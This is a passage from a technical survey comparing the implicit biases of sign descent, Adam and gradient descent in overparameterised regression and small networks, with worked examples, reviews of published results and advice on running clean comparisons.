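| Unique feature, positive example | 1 | 21/299 ≈ 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Unique feature, negative example | −1 | −25/299 ≈ −0.084 | −0.25 |
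| Prediction for a new positive case | | 0.930 | 0.75 |
| Prediction for a new negative case | | −0.582 | 0.25 |

The unique features of a new case were zero throughout training and have no weight, so only the true and constant features affect its prediction. With sign descent, the two constant features together add 1/2 to every prediction, and the true feature can subtract only 1/4. Sign descent therefore predicts that every new case is positive. Its error rate equals the proportion of negative cases, which can be arbitrarily close to one half in this design, while gradient descent makes no errors.

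The unique features do not affect predictions on new cases, but the failure depends on them. In training, each negative example's five unique features contribute −5/4. This outweighs the constant features, which push the prediction the wrong way, so the error does not show up. Without the constant features, only the true feature would affect predictions on new cases, and any positive weight on it would classify them all correctly.

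The closed form that Wilson and colleagues print for gradient descent doesn't quite match this data set. It corresponds to three unique features per negative example instead of five, and it omits the minus sign of α₋. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the correct solution is

α₊ = (4n₋ + 5)/D and α₋ = −(4n₊ + 1)/D,
where D = 8n₊n₋ + 15n₊ + 3n₋ + 5.

Their conclusion still holds and is slightly stronger. They state that gradient descent makes no errors if n₊ is greater than n₋/3, but with the corrected solution, one example of each class is enough.

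### Memorised noise in a small network

*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has two patches, and the network applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to both. One patch contains only the true feature, with the value y in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. The other contains noise, which consists of normally distributed values with standard deviation σ in k randomly chosen entries and a weak reversed copy of the feature, −αy, in the first entry.

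Early in training, one step of sign descent with step size η raises a filter's response to the true feature by at most η, because the feature's l1 norm is 1. It raises the response to an example's noise by about η times the noise's l1 norm, which is proportional to kσ. For gradient descent, the corresponding quantities are squared l2 norms, 1 for the feature and kσ² for the noise. The noise term is also divided by n, because each noise patch belongs to one example while all the examples share the feature. The theory assumes values of k and σ for which the noise has a much larger l1 norm than the feature but a smaller l2 norm.

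Zou and colleagues tested this with 200 examples, patches of length 1,000, k = 100 and σ = 0.1. With these values, the noise has an l1 norm of about 8 and an l2 norm of about 1, and the feature's l2 norm is also 1. Gradient descent must therefore prefer the feature here mainly because the examples share it, as in the linear model. Adam and gradient descent both reached zero training error. On new data, gradient descent made no errors and Adam got 88.4% of cases wrong.

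An error rate far above one half means the network has learned the feature with the wrong sign. The activation function raises positive responses to a power of at least 3, so patches with a large response also have a large influence on the gradient. Once a filter responds strongly to the memorised noise, the reversed copy of the feature outweighs the feature itself, and the weight on the first entry falls below zero. A linear model with shared weights can't do this, because the two copies would add up to (1 − α)y, which still has the right sign.

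The same activation strengthens gradient descent's preference for the feature. Each response grows at a rate proportional to a power of its size, so a modest lead quickly becomes a large one. In the proof, the response to the feature reaches its full size while the responses to noise are still about as small as they were at the start. In linear regression the lead persists but isn't amplified this way.

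*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024) later found a similar pattern in a two-layer transformer. It proves that sign descent lowers the training loss quickly but memorises noise in the attention layer and does poorly on new data. In its experiments, Adam was also more sensitive to noise than gradient descent.

### Whether weight decay removes the difference

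Zou and colleagues object that any amount of weight decay removes the effect in linear examples like that of Wilson and colleagues. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss gives it a single minimum, so every method that trains successfully ends there. In linear regression that minimum is the ridge solution. The network that Zou and colleagues study, however, has a loss with many minima. Weight decay matters only after the optimiser has learned either the feature or the noise, and it then preserves whichever it learned.

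The objection is correct about the final minimum, but reaching it can require very small steps. With a fixed step size, sign descent keeps moving back and forth, so residuals remain, and their gradients can easily outweigh that of a tiny penalty. The objection also assumes that the penalty is part of the loss, whereas AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights directly. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result that full-batch AdamW can converge only to points that satisfy the optimality conditions under a limit on the l-infinity norm. AdamW therefore need not end at the ridge solution.

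### Small batches restore part of the lead

All the calculations so far use the full training set at every step. Gradient descent reaches the same endpoint with mini-batches, but sign descent doesn't, because the sign of a sum is not the sum of the signs. The extreme case of one example per step is easy to work out. The update for example i is

w ← w + η sign(rᵢ) sign(xᵢ),

so from zero the weights are always a combination of the vectors sign(xᵢ). Let S be the matrix with these vectors as rows. If the method converges to an exact fit and XSᵀ is invertible, its endpoint is

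Sᵀ(XSᵀ)⁻¹y.

Unlike full-batch sign descent, this version has a formula for its endpoint on general data.

In the data set of Wilson and colleagues, every feature value is −1, 0 or 1, so S = X and the formula gives the minimum-norm solution. With one example per step and suitably shrinking steps, sign descent reaches the same solution as gradient descent and classifies every new case correctly. During the first pass, with small steps, the true feature's weight moves up ten times, each constant feature's weight moves up six times and down four, and each unique feature's weight moves once. The net movements are therefore 10, 2 and ±1, which are the entries of Xᵀy.

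In the random model, sign descent with small batches recovers only part of gradient descent's advantage. The relevant weight moves in the same direction at each of the n steps in the first pass, whereas an irrelevant weight moves up and down at random and ends up about √n steps from zero. This restores the factor √n but not the factor a, because the size of each step still doesn't depend on the size of the feature. With the same approximations as before, the signal-to-noise ratio at the endpoint is a√(n/p). In the example this ratio is 1, which gives an error rate of 16%, compared with 46% for full-batch sign descent and almost zero for gradient descent.

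Tang and colleagues prove a related result for Adam with mini-batches, using almost the same network and data as the 2021 analysis. If each batch contains a fixed fraction of the data, Adam fits the training set perfectly but gets about half or more of new cases wrong. If each pass has at least a constant times log(1/ε) batches, where ε is the stability constant, the error on new cases is close to zero.

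Their proof uses weight decay. The feature is present in every batch, so its weight advances at nearly every step. A weight on a noise entry receives a gradient from the loss only when the batch includes the one example with that noise. At the other steps, its only gradient comes from the weight-decay penalty. That gradient is tiny, but Adam's division enlarges it to nearly a full step towards zero, which erases what the weight has just memorised. Full-batch Adam memorises noise because it is insensitive to gradient size, and the same insensitivity helps mini-batch Adam remove that noise from the weights.

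The same mechanism limits how much weight decay Adam can use. If the penalty's gradient is larger than the loss gradient at the start, it determines the direction of every step and training makes no progress. AdamW avoids this problem because it doesn't apply the division to its weight decay. On the image data set CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 16, Adam's test error rose steeply when the weight decay exceeded 0.05, while AdamW's remained stable up to 0.5. At fixed weight decay, the test error of both methods rose sharply once the batch size passed a critical value. However, Tang and colleagues point out that some modern image networks train well with large batches, which their theory doesn't predict.

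### Irrelevant features that are strong

In all these examples, the irrelevant features are individually weak and cause harm because there are many of them. A single strong irrelevant feature can change which method does better. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) argues that gradient descent tends to learn simple solutions while Adam uses a richer set of features, which can help when the simplest feature is misleading. On a synthetic classification task, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32% higher than gradient descent's at a comparable training loss.

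*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that the outcome depends on the strength of the misleading feature. Its experiments add a pixel to images of digits, and this pixel matches the label in most or all of the training data. When the pixel is faint, stochastic gradient descent does better than Adam and Muon. As the pixel becomes brighter, it comes to dominate the predictions, which hurts stochastic gradient descent more than Adam and Muon.

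The earlier formulas for one training example show the same reversal, because sign descent gives small features a larger share of the prediction than gradient descent does, and large features a smaller share. Suppose an image has 100 digit pixels of brightness 0.5 and one misleading pixel. If the misleading pixel has brightness 1, its share is 3.8% under gradient descent and 2.0% under sign descent. At brightness 5, the shares are 50% and 9%, and at brightness 0.1 they are 0.04% and 0.2%.

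## Predicting which solution does better on new data

Sign descent does badly when one feature is relevant and thousands are irrelevant, but it can do better than gradient descent when many weak features carry the information. The random model from the previous calculations shows the second case if k features, rather than one, equal ay. The labels are still 1 or −1, and p features are still standard normal noise.

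### Many weak relevant features

As before, the residuals stay nearly proportional to the labels, so gradient descent's weights are proportional to the entries of Xᵀy. These are an for each relevant feature and about √n for a typical irrelevant one. On a new example, the relevant features together contribute k × a × an, and the irrelevant ones add noise with standard deviation √p × √n. Sign descent gives every weight the same absolute value, so its signal is k × a and its noise is √p. The signal-to-noise ratios are therefore

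gradient descent: ka²√(n/p)
sign descent: ka/√p.

The first is a√n times the second, so sign descent does better when a√n is below 1. In that case, a relevant feature's gradient entry is smaller than a typical chance correlation. Gradient descent then gives the relevant features smaller weights than the irrelevant ones, while sign descent gives them all weights of the same size.

With n = 100, p = 10,000, a = 0.05 and k = 2,000, the product a√n is 0.5.

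| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each relevant feature | 0.00048 | 0.00111 |
| Typical weight on an irrelevant feature | 0.00095 | 0.00111 |
| Signal in a new prediction | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New cases with the wrong sign | 31% | 16% |
| Mean squared error on new cases | 0.92 | 0.80 |

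These figures rest on the same two approximations as before, and the one for sign descent has an error of about 11% here.

Gradient descent would have the same error rate on new data if these 2,000 weak features were replaced by a single feature of strength 0.05 × √2,000, or about 2.24, because a rotation turns one into the other. Sign descent gets 16% of new cases wrong with the 2,000 features, but it would get 49% wrong with the single feature, where its ratio would be 0.022.

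The relevant features in this example are weak, but each is an exact multiple of the label, with no noise. If each one also had its own standard normal noise, like the irrelevant features, only 69% of the relevant weights would move in the right direction under sign descent. The ratios would be about 0.45 for gradient descent and 0.35 for sign descent, with error rates of 33% and 36%, so gradient descent would do better again. For these values of n, p, a and k, sign descent does better only if the noise in a relevant feature is less than about 0.7 times that in an irrelevant one. A small a√n is therefore not enough for sign descent to do better; the relevant features must also be small in scale and fairly free of noise.

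### An exact test for features of equal size

Suppose the features of a new example are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The expected squared error of a weight vector w, apart from the noise in the new label, is then ‖w − w*‖², where w* holds the true weights. All interpolating solutions share the same row-space part, so they also share the row-space part of this error, including everything that label noise in the training data adds to it. They differ only in

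‖u − z‖²,

where u is the null-space part of the endpoint and z is the null-space part of the true weights. Gradient descent from zero has u = 0, which makes this term ‖z‖². Sign descent therefore has the smaller error exactly when

u·z > ½‖u‖².

Sign descent does better on new data only if the null-space part it adds points far enough towards the part of the true solution that the training data don't determine.

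In the three-weight example, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0) and labels 1 and 10, the true weights determine which method has the lower error. If they are (1, 3, −3), the error is 2.57 for gradient descent and 0.16 for sign flow. If they are (−3.5, 4.5, 0), the error is 16.1 for gradient descent and 27.2 for sign flow. Both sets of true weights fit the training labels exactly.

On average, however, u helps only if it is correlated with z. Sign descent computes u from the inputs and labels, and the labels depend on the true weights only through their row-space part. If z and −z are equally likely for any given row-space part, then u·z averages to zero and sign descent's expected error exceeds the minimum-norm solution's by the average of ‖u‖². Without known structure in the true weights, the minimum-norm solution is therefore the better choice.

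In 2020, Vaswani and colleagues looked for the fixed preconditioner with the lowest upper bound on the error. They found that without label noise, none improves uniformly on the minimum-norm solution, even if the features' covariance is known. With noisy labels they could improve the bound, but it was too loose to lead to better solutions in practice. In their regression experiments with features derived from small neural networks, Adagrad's test error depended heavily on the step size, while the minimum-norm solution predicted well throughout.

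Shah and colleagues found only small differences between Adagrad and gradient descent, and these could easily reverse on another draw of the data. With 10 examples, Adagrad's endpoint was 8.92 from the true weights and gradient descent's was 9.08. With 40 examples, the distances were 4.37 and 4.31. These figures are averages over five starting points, apparently on a single draw. The features were independent standard normal variables, so the design gave no reason to expect the null-space part of Adagrad's solution to match that of the true weights.

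### The challenge to the 2017 verdict

Wilson and colleagues had concluded that adaptive methods tend to generalise worse, because on their data set these methods classify every new case as positive. Shah and colleagues changed one detail of that data set by multiplying the true feature by a small number ℓ, so that it equals ℓ or −ℓ instead of 1 or −1. They compared gradient descent with Adam and with the Adagrad variant that moves weights furthest when their gradient entries are smallest. The table gives each method's accuracy on 10,000 new cases and its median distance from the minimum-norm solution over 100 data sets.

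| n | ℓ | Gradient descent | Adam | Adagrad variant | Distance, Adam | Distance, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/32 | 63% | 91% | 100% | 0.101 | 46,924 |
| 10 | 1/16 | 53% | 87% | 100% | 0.086 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 58% | 84% | 99% | 0.076 | 112 |
| 50 | 1/32 | 77% | 88% | 100% | 0.027 | 3,574 |
| 50 | 1/16 | 80% | 89% | 100% | 0.063 | 444 |
| 50 | 1/8 | 91% | 89% | 100% | 0.177 | 55 |

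Closeness to the minimum-norm solution is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on new data. Gradient descent stayed within 10⁻¹⁴ of that solution, yet Adam was more accurate in five of the six settings. The Adagrad variant was almost perfectly accurate at distances of up to tens of thousands from the minimum-norm solution.

The variant's first step explains its success on the smallest data sets. With n = 10 and ℓ = 1/32, the true feature's entry in Xᵀy is 10/32, or about 0.31, while each unique feature's entry is 1 or −1. The first step is proportional to the inverse cube of the entry, so it moves the true feature's weight about 33 times as far as a unique feature's. The design therefore suits a method that takes larger steps where gradient entries are small, much as the 2017 design suited gradient descent.

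Adam's lead is harder to explain. In a sample of 6 positive and 4 negative examples with ℓ = 1/8, the minimum-norm solution predicts 0.73 for a new positive case and 0.63 for a new negative one. The condition of Wilson and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 still holds, with c = 3 + ℓ, so sign descent and Adam (with ε = 0) should end with every active weight at ±0.32, which gives predictions of 0.68 for the positive case and 0.60 for the negative one. Both solutions classify every new case as positive, so their accuracies should be equal, and a smaller ℓ makes the true feature matter even less. The reported gap between gradient descent and Adam must come from some detail missing from the printed design.

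The calculation still supports a weaker version of the challenge. Gradient descent made no errors on the original data set because the true feature was as large as the others. That feature's share of the prediction falls with the square of its size, so shrinking it to an eighth is enough to remove gradient descent's advantage over sign descent. Shah and colleagues concluded only that the better method depends on the problem. Their image experiments on CIFAR-100 also support this conclusion. Adam did at least as well as plain gradient methods on two networks, where its weights were twice as large in l2 norm, and slightly worse on two others.

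### Bias, variance and the size of the relevant features

Amari and colleagues made the comparison more precise in 2020 by splitting the error into bias and variance. If we keep the training inputs fixed and redraw the label noise many times, the bias is the squared error of the average fit, and the variance measures how much the individual fits scatter around it. Their results are exact in the limit where n and d grow together in a fixed ratio, and apply to gradient descent with any fixed preconditioner P that satisfies some regularity conditions.

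The variance is at least

σ²n/(d − n),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Natural gradient descent, which in this setting uses the inverse of the features' covariance matrix as P, attains this minimum. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the minimum is 0.11σ². If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, ordinary gradient descent attains it too. Parts of the target that no linear model can represent act much like extra label noise, so they also favour natural gradient descent.

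The P that gives the lowest bias depends on the true weights. If these weights are random and their covariance matrix has the same principal directions as that of the features, the best P is the weights' covariance matrix, so steps should be larger in directions where the true weights are likely to be large. This matrix is usually not known in advance. Gradient descent has lower bias than natural gradient descent when the true weights are about equally large in all directions, but higher bias when they are concentrated in the directions where the inputs vary least. Amari and colleagues call this second case misalignment.

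The example with 2,000 weak features is a case of misalignment, since the features that matter have a size of 0.05 and the irrelevant ones have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each gradient entry by the size of its feature raises gradient descent's signal-to-noise ratio from 0.5 to 10. Sign descent with one example per step also reaches about 10, because taking the sign of a feature value divides it by its own size, which has almost the same effect. Full-batch sign descent reaches only 1.0, because it loses the factor √n.

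Amari and colleagues also studied preconditioners between those of gradient descent and natural gradient descent, such as the covariance matrix raised to a power between 0 and −1. Moving towards natural gradient descent lowers the variance and, when the true weights are equally large in all directions, tends to raise the bias. The power −1/2 corresponds to the square-root scaling in Adagrad and Adam. With noisy labels, an intermediate preconditioner can do better on new data than either method. In their experiments with small neural networks, more label noise hurt gradient descent faster than natural gradient descent, as the linear theory predicts.

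This theory does not carry over directly to full-batch sign descent. With a fixed preconditioner, the endpoint is a linear function of the labels, so the effects of the true weights and the noise add. In sign descent, the same noise can have different effects depending on the true weights, because the noise alters the steps at which each gradient entry switches sign.

### Exact errors for four norms

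In June 2025, *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* extended such exact calculations beyond quadratic norms. It gives the limiting error of the fits with the smallest l1, l2, l3 and l-infinity norms when the features are normally distributed and the true weights are drawn independently from a chosen distribution. If the potential is a sum of one convex function per weight, the error follows from two equations in two unknowns. The l-infinity norm is not such a sum, so it needs a separate derivation. The comparisons scale the true weights to an average square of 1 and use label noise with standard deviation σ of 0.3 or 0.7.

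| True weights | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 30% normally distributed, the rest zero | l1 beats l2 for some values of n/d | l2 clearly beats l1 and is close to the best possible |
| Each 1 or −1 | l2 and l3 both beat l-infinity | The same, with a wider gap |
| Normally distributed | l2 is the best possible | l2 is the best possible |

The last row assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance. When the features had two different variances, l2 did nearly as well as the best possible at low noise but much worse at high noise. At high noise, the best potential penalises large predictions, as natural gradient descent does.

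In the second row, modest label noise is enough to make the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm do worse than the l2 and l3 fits. This is surprising because weights of 1 or −1 should suit the l-infinity norm perfectly, and without noise that fit recovers them exactly once n exceeds about half of d. But an exact fit has to match the noise as well as the signal, and a norm that imposes a strong structure on the weights can amplify the noise more than it helps to recover the signal.

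For equal-variance features, the minimum-norm (l2) solution has the error

1 − n/d + σ²/(1 − n/d),

including the noise in the new label. The first part, 1 − n/d, is the share of the true weights hidden in the null space, and the other term is the cost of fitting noise. With n/d = 0.5 the error is 0.68 for σ = 0.3 and 1.48 for σ = 0.7, while always predicting zero gives 1.09 and 1.49. The error is lowest at n/d = 1 − σ. For σ = 0.7 this means 30 examples per 100 features, and beyond that point additional examples make the exact fit worse.

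The l-infinity curve is only a guide to sign descent, because sign descent generally ends at a different exact fit from the one with the smallest l-infinity norm. The smallest-norm fit typically has d − n + 1 weights tied at the same maximum absolute value. The limiting formula reflects this, since each fitted weight is the true weight plus normally distributed noise, cut off at a common maximum. Sign descent's weights need not end up tied. In the three-weight example, the smallest-norm fit (1, 3, −3) has two tied weights, while sign flow's endpoint has none.

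The two solutions are close only when a multiple of sign(Xᵀy) nearly fits the data. At n/d = 0.3 that approximation is off by about 68%, but at n/d = 0.01 it is off by only about 12%, and we can then estimate sign descent's error directly. For equal-variance normal features and many small true weights with a total squared length of 1, the errors without the new label's noise are approximately

gradient descent: 1 − 2n/d + (1 + σ²)n/d
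sign descent: 1 − 2n/d + 1.57(1 + σ²)n/d.

The middle term is the gain from pointing towards the true weights, which is the same for both methods. The last term is the squared length of the fitted weights, which is π/2 times as large for sign descent. With n/d = 0.01 and σ = 0.3, the error is 0.991 for gradient descent and 0.997 for sign descent. Sign descent would do even worse if a few true weights were large, because the sign function limits how much weight a strong feature can receive. Within this approximation, gradient descent therefore has the lower error whatever the true weights are, which agrees with the exact l-infinity results. Sign descent's advantage in the example with 2,000 weak features came from the difference in feature sizes.

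### One-pass training is a different comparison

Some of the most precise results on sign descent concern training that uses each example only once. Each step uses new data, so the model never has to fit a fixed sample exactly, and there are no interpolating solutions to choose between. These results compare sign descent with gradient descent by how fast the error on new data falls and how low it gets. Sign descent can do better in this setting, but that implies nothing about its interpolating solution.

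*Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) derives differential equations that describe sign descent's error during one-pass training with normally distributed inputs. The equations also tracked the error well on image and film-review data. The paper identifies four ways sign descent differs from stochastic gradient descent: it increases its effective step size as the error shrinks, responds differently to label noise, divides each gradient entry by the standard deviation of its feature, and changes the correlations of the gradient noise.

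The response to label noise depends on the factor

F = E[exp(−ε²/(4R))] × √(1 + E[ε²]/(2R)),

where ε is now the noise in a label and R is half the mean squared error apart from that noise. If all features are uncorrelated with equal variance, and each method uses the step size that lowers its error fastest at every moment, sign descent's rate of progress is 4F²/π² times that of stochastic gradient descent. Sign descent is therefore faster only if F exceeds π/2, or about 1.57.

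For normally distributed noise, F is always 1, so sign descent progresses at 41% of the speed of stochastic gradient descent. For other noise, F approaches √(2πE[ε²]) times the density of the noise at zero late in training. This gives 0.72 for uniform noise, a relative speed of 21%. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces occasional very large errors, it gives 1.60, a relative speed of 103%. Heavier tails favour sign descent further because, with one example per step, it ignores the size of the residual, so an extreme label can't cause an extreme step. With Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance, sign descent converged in simulations, but stochastic gradient descent does not converge.

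Noise that is never close to zero has the opposite effect. If every label is off by exactly 1 or −1, then near the true weights the noise alone determines the sign of each residual. F falls towards zero, and the error effectively stops improving. Larger batches weaken both effects, because averaging brings the noise closer to a normal distribution if its variance is finite.

Dividing by each feature's standard deviation helps most when the features are uncorrelated but differ greatly in size. Xiao and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by dividing the average eigenvalue of the relevant matrix by the smallest. If half the features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01, this ratio is 50.5 for stochastic gradient descent and 5.5 for sign descent. Randomly rotating the features removes the benefit because they then all have nearly the same variance.

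*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies how the error depends on model size and training time. In its model, the i-th direction of the input has variance i^(−2α) and the true weight along it is i^(−β). The learner sees only M random combinations of the inputs and trains for N steps with step size γ. The labels contain no added noise. The error has one part that training cannot remove, two that come from unfinished learning, and one caused by the randomness of single-example gradients.

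Sign descent speeds up the remaining learning through an effect Kim and colleagues call drift normalisation. Its steps don't shrink with the error, so its advantage over stochastic gradient descent grows as the error falls. If a part of the error falls as N^(−q) under stochastic gradient descent, it falls as N^(−2q/(2−q)) under sign descent. For α = 1 and β = 1/2, the main part has q = 1, so doubling the number of steps halves that part under stochastic gradient descent and quarters it under sign descent.

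Under stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, the gradient noise fades as the error falls. Because sign descent takes steps of constant length, its noise leaves an error that further training can't reduce, proportional to γ²M when α is at least 1/2. Kim and colleagues call this change in the noise term "noise reshaping", and it can still favour sign descent once the step size is tuned. For α above 1/2, a smaller step size raises the noise term of stochastic gradient descent but lowers that of sign descent, so sign descent can reduce its noise with smaller steps in larger models.

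Kim and colleagues then compared the methods at a fixed computing budget MN, using the best model size and constant step size for each. When gradient noise limits how fast stochastic gradient descent's error falls as the budget grows, sign descent's error can fall faster. Holding the step size steady and then reducing it improves sign descent's rate further when the input variances fall quickly and the true weights fall slowly (large α and small β).

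## Running a comparison that shows the bias and not an artefact

A laptop is enough to test these predictions. The formula for w_mn gives gradient descent's endpoint in advance, and synthetic data have known true weights, so each run has an exact answer to compare with. It is harder to ensure that a difference between the two methods comes from their implicit biases and not from how the runs were set up.

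### The procedure

The random model with one relevant feature is a good first data set because the earlier calculations predict the result. With n = 100, p = 10,000 and a = 10, gradient descent should classify almost every new case correctly, and sign descent should get nearly half of them wrong.

```
for each seed
    draw X, y and test data from known true weights
    w_mn = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y
    for each method and each starting step size η
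        w = 0
        while ‖Xw − y‖ > 10⁻⁶ ‖y‖ and steps remain
            g = Xᵀ(Xw − y)
            gradient descent:  w = w − ηg
            sign descent:      w = w − η sign(g)
                               halve η if the loss stops falling
        if steps ran out: list the run as failed and go on
        record distance to minimum norm   ‖w − w_mn‖
               null-space component       ‖w − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xw‖
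               mean |relevant weight| / mean |irrelevant weight|
               error on the test data
```

When the fit is exact, the two recorded lengths, the distance to w_mn and the size of the null-space component, are equal. Otherwise the distance also includes a row-space error of up to ‖r‖/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of X. The training loss should therefore be small enough that ‖r‖/σ is tiny compared with the null-space component. In the three-weight example with labels 1 and 10, sign flow's null-space component is 1.20. Stopping at a loss of 0.05 would allow a row-space error of up to 0.29, almost a quarter of that. The example is also a useful test of the code, because gradient descent should end at (−0.286, 3.429, −2.143) and sign descent, with small steps, at about (0.68, 3.107, −2.787).

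*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison of this kind on the classification data of Wilson and colleagues, tracking the training loss, the test loss and the distance of the weights from the span of the gradients. Sign descent, with or without momentum, ended far from the span and had a test loss above 0.8. This matches the exact solution given earlier, in which sign descent predicts 0.75 for new positive cases and 0.25 for new negative ones, giving a mean squared error of 0.81 if the classes are equally common.

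Their experiment included a valuable control, a version of sign descent with error feedback. At each step it computes

p = ηg + e,  Δ = (‖p‖₁/d) sign(p),  w ← w − Δ,  e ← p − Δ.

The vector e stores the error in each sign step, and the next step corrects for it. Subtracting the last two updates shows that w − e changes by −ηg, so w − e stays in the row space. The weights therefore have the same null-space component as e, and it vanishes if e does. In the experiment, the distance from the span rose at first and then fell to zero, and the test loss fell with it. This version still moves every weight by the same amount in each step, so the result links sign descent's poor test loss to the null-space component that builds up without correction.

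### Runs that never fit the data

With a constant step size η and one training example, each step of sign descent changes the prediction by η‖x‖₁. The earlier input, with one entry of 1 and 100 entries of 0.1, has an l1 norm of 11, so with η = 0.01 each step changes the prediction by 0.11. The prediction reaches 0.99 after nine steps, then alternates between 1.10 and 0.99 forever. The residual alternates between −0.10 and 0.01, and for other labels it could be as large as 0.11.

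The loss in this run alternates between 0.00005 and 0.005. A program that stops when the loss drops below 0.0001 would count the run as a success, even though the step size still limits the fit. Checking the loss over several consecutive steps reveals the alternation.

With several examples, one step changes the loss by exactly

−η‖g‖₁ + ½η²‖X sign(g)‖².

The first term dominates far from a fit. Near a fit, the gradient is small, so the second term dominates and the loss stops falling. In the earlier three-weight run with η = 0.1, the loss ends up alternating between 0.02 and 0.085. The residuals on such a plateau are proportional to η, so halving the step size should lower the loss to roughly a quarter of its value. If it doesn't, something other than the step size is keeping the loss from falling.

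Halving η whenever the loss stalls solves the problem. In the one-example case, about 20 halvings reduce the largest possible residual from 0.11 to 10⁻⁷. Halving η on a fixed schedule is riskier, because the steps may not add up to enough for the weights to reach a fit. Multiplying the sign vector by the gradient's l1 norm, as in steepest descent, also works, because the steps then shrink with the error.

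*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows how a stalled run can mislead. A model that multiplies two weight matrices had to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements, and the error is the relative distance from the true one. With a constant step size, sign descent with momentum (signum) stalled at a training loss of 0.05. Its error there was 0.009, which looks like almost perfect recovery. With a decaying step size, the loss fell below 10⁻⁷ and the error rose to 0.445. Judged by the stalled run alone, sign descent would seem to share gradient descent's preference for low-rank solutions, but the run that fitted the data had lost most of that preference.

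A stall doesn't always distort the result. In the same experiments, RMSprop with a constant step size stalled at a loss of about 0.0003 with a score of 0.527. With a decaying step size, it fit the data and its score was the same to three decimals. The second run was needed to establish that the stall hadn't affected the score.

An exact fit also doesn't show that a result comes from the method's bias rather than its step-size schedule. When Singh lengthened signum's step-size decay from 20,000 steps to 40,000 and then 60,000, its score improved from 0.445 to 0.054 and then to 0.000. With a starting step size one third as large, the score stayed between 0.65 and 0.72 throughout. Such an experiment therefore tests the schedule as well as the method. In linear regression too, sign descent's endpoint depends on the step sizes, so a single schedule can't represent the method.

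### How large a difference has to be

Two runs of the same method never agree exactly, because they stop slightly short of a perfect fit and computers round their results. To find out how much of a measured distance this explains, Singh ran gradient descent with two different step sizes on four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at every pixel. The distance between the two solutions was the noise floor, and all runs were compared at the same training loss. As Adam's step size shrank, the distance between its solution and gradient descent's levelled off at 500 to 6,000 times the floor. For a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights, the distance came within a factor of 15 of the floor on every image.

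The same control takes little compute in linear regression, where gradient descent's endpoint doesn't depend on the step size. If two gradient descent runs start from zero and end at different points, the cause must be unfinished training, rounding or a mistake in the code. For sign descent, it helps to plot the null-space component against the starting step size. If the curve levels off as the steps shrink, its limit is the value for sign flow on that data set.

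Choosing step sizes by test error can change which optimiser does better. On one of the images, Singh first picked the step size with the lowest training loss, and gradient descent's error on held-out entries was 0.015, against 0.026 for Adam. When Singh searched a wider range of step sizes and selected by held-out error, Adam came out 3.1% ahead. Both results are valid, but the second measures tuned performance. A study of implicit bias should report results for the whole range of step sizes, or fix a selection rule that uses only the training data.

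The comparison also needs a rule for failed runs. In a larger version of the matrix task, one of ten RMSprop runs ended with a training loss of 6.5, and including it would have improved the method's average error from 0.665 to 0.615. Dropping failed runs without reporting them would be just as bad, because a method may fail more often on some kinds of data than on others. The report should therefore include the number of failed runs.

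Both methods should use the same data for each seed. The difference between their errors then varies much less than the errors themselves, so a modest number of seeds is enough for a useful confidence interval.

### The stability constant

Ghane and colleagues replace Adam with the smoothed rule g/(|g| + ε). This rule acts like sign descent while the gradients are much larger than ε, and like gradient descent with step size η/ε once they are much smaller. Since gradients shrink as the fit improves, nearly all of the null-space component comes from early training.

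The one-example case has an exact solution. For the input (1, 2) with label 1, let c = 2w₁ − w₂, which measures the movement along the null-space direction (2, −1). With infinitely small steps, dividing the rate of change of c by that of the residual r gives

dc/dr = −2r/(5ε + 6r).

Integrating from r = 1 down to r = 0 gives the final value

c = ⅓ [1 − (5ε/6) log(1 + 6/(5ε))],

where log is the natural logarithm. Sign flow has c = 1/3 and gradient descent has c = 0.

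| ε | Endpoint | Null-space component relative to sign flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, 0.333) | 100% |
| 0.01 | (0.328, 0.336) | 96% |
| 0.1 | (0.305, 0.348) | 79% |
| 1 | (0.246, 0.377) | 34% |
| 10 | (0.207, 0.396) | 6% |

With ε = 0.1, training after the residual falls below 0.01 contributes only 0.07% of the final null-space component, so training longer can't turn a smoothed run into a sign descent run.

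The effect of ε depends on its size relative to the gradients. Multiplying all the labels by 100 has the same effect on the relative size of the null-space component as dividing ε by 100. Averaging the loss over 100 examples instead of summing it has the same effect as multiplying ε by 100. Neither change affects plain sign descent. Reports that give ε should therefore also give the typical size of the first gradient.

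A constant step size can also fail when ε is positive. Late training is gradient descent with step size η/ε, so it converges only if η is below 2ε/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of X. For the input (1, 2), this limit is 0.4ε. With Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, η must be below 4 × 10⁻⁹. With η = 0.01, ε must exceed 0.025, which is already enough to remove about 8% of the null-space component.

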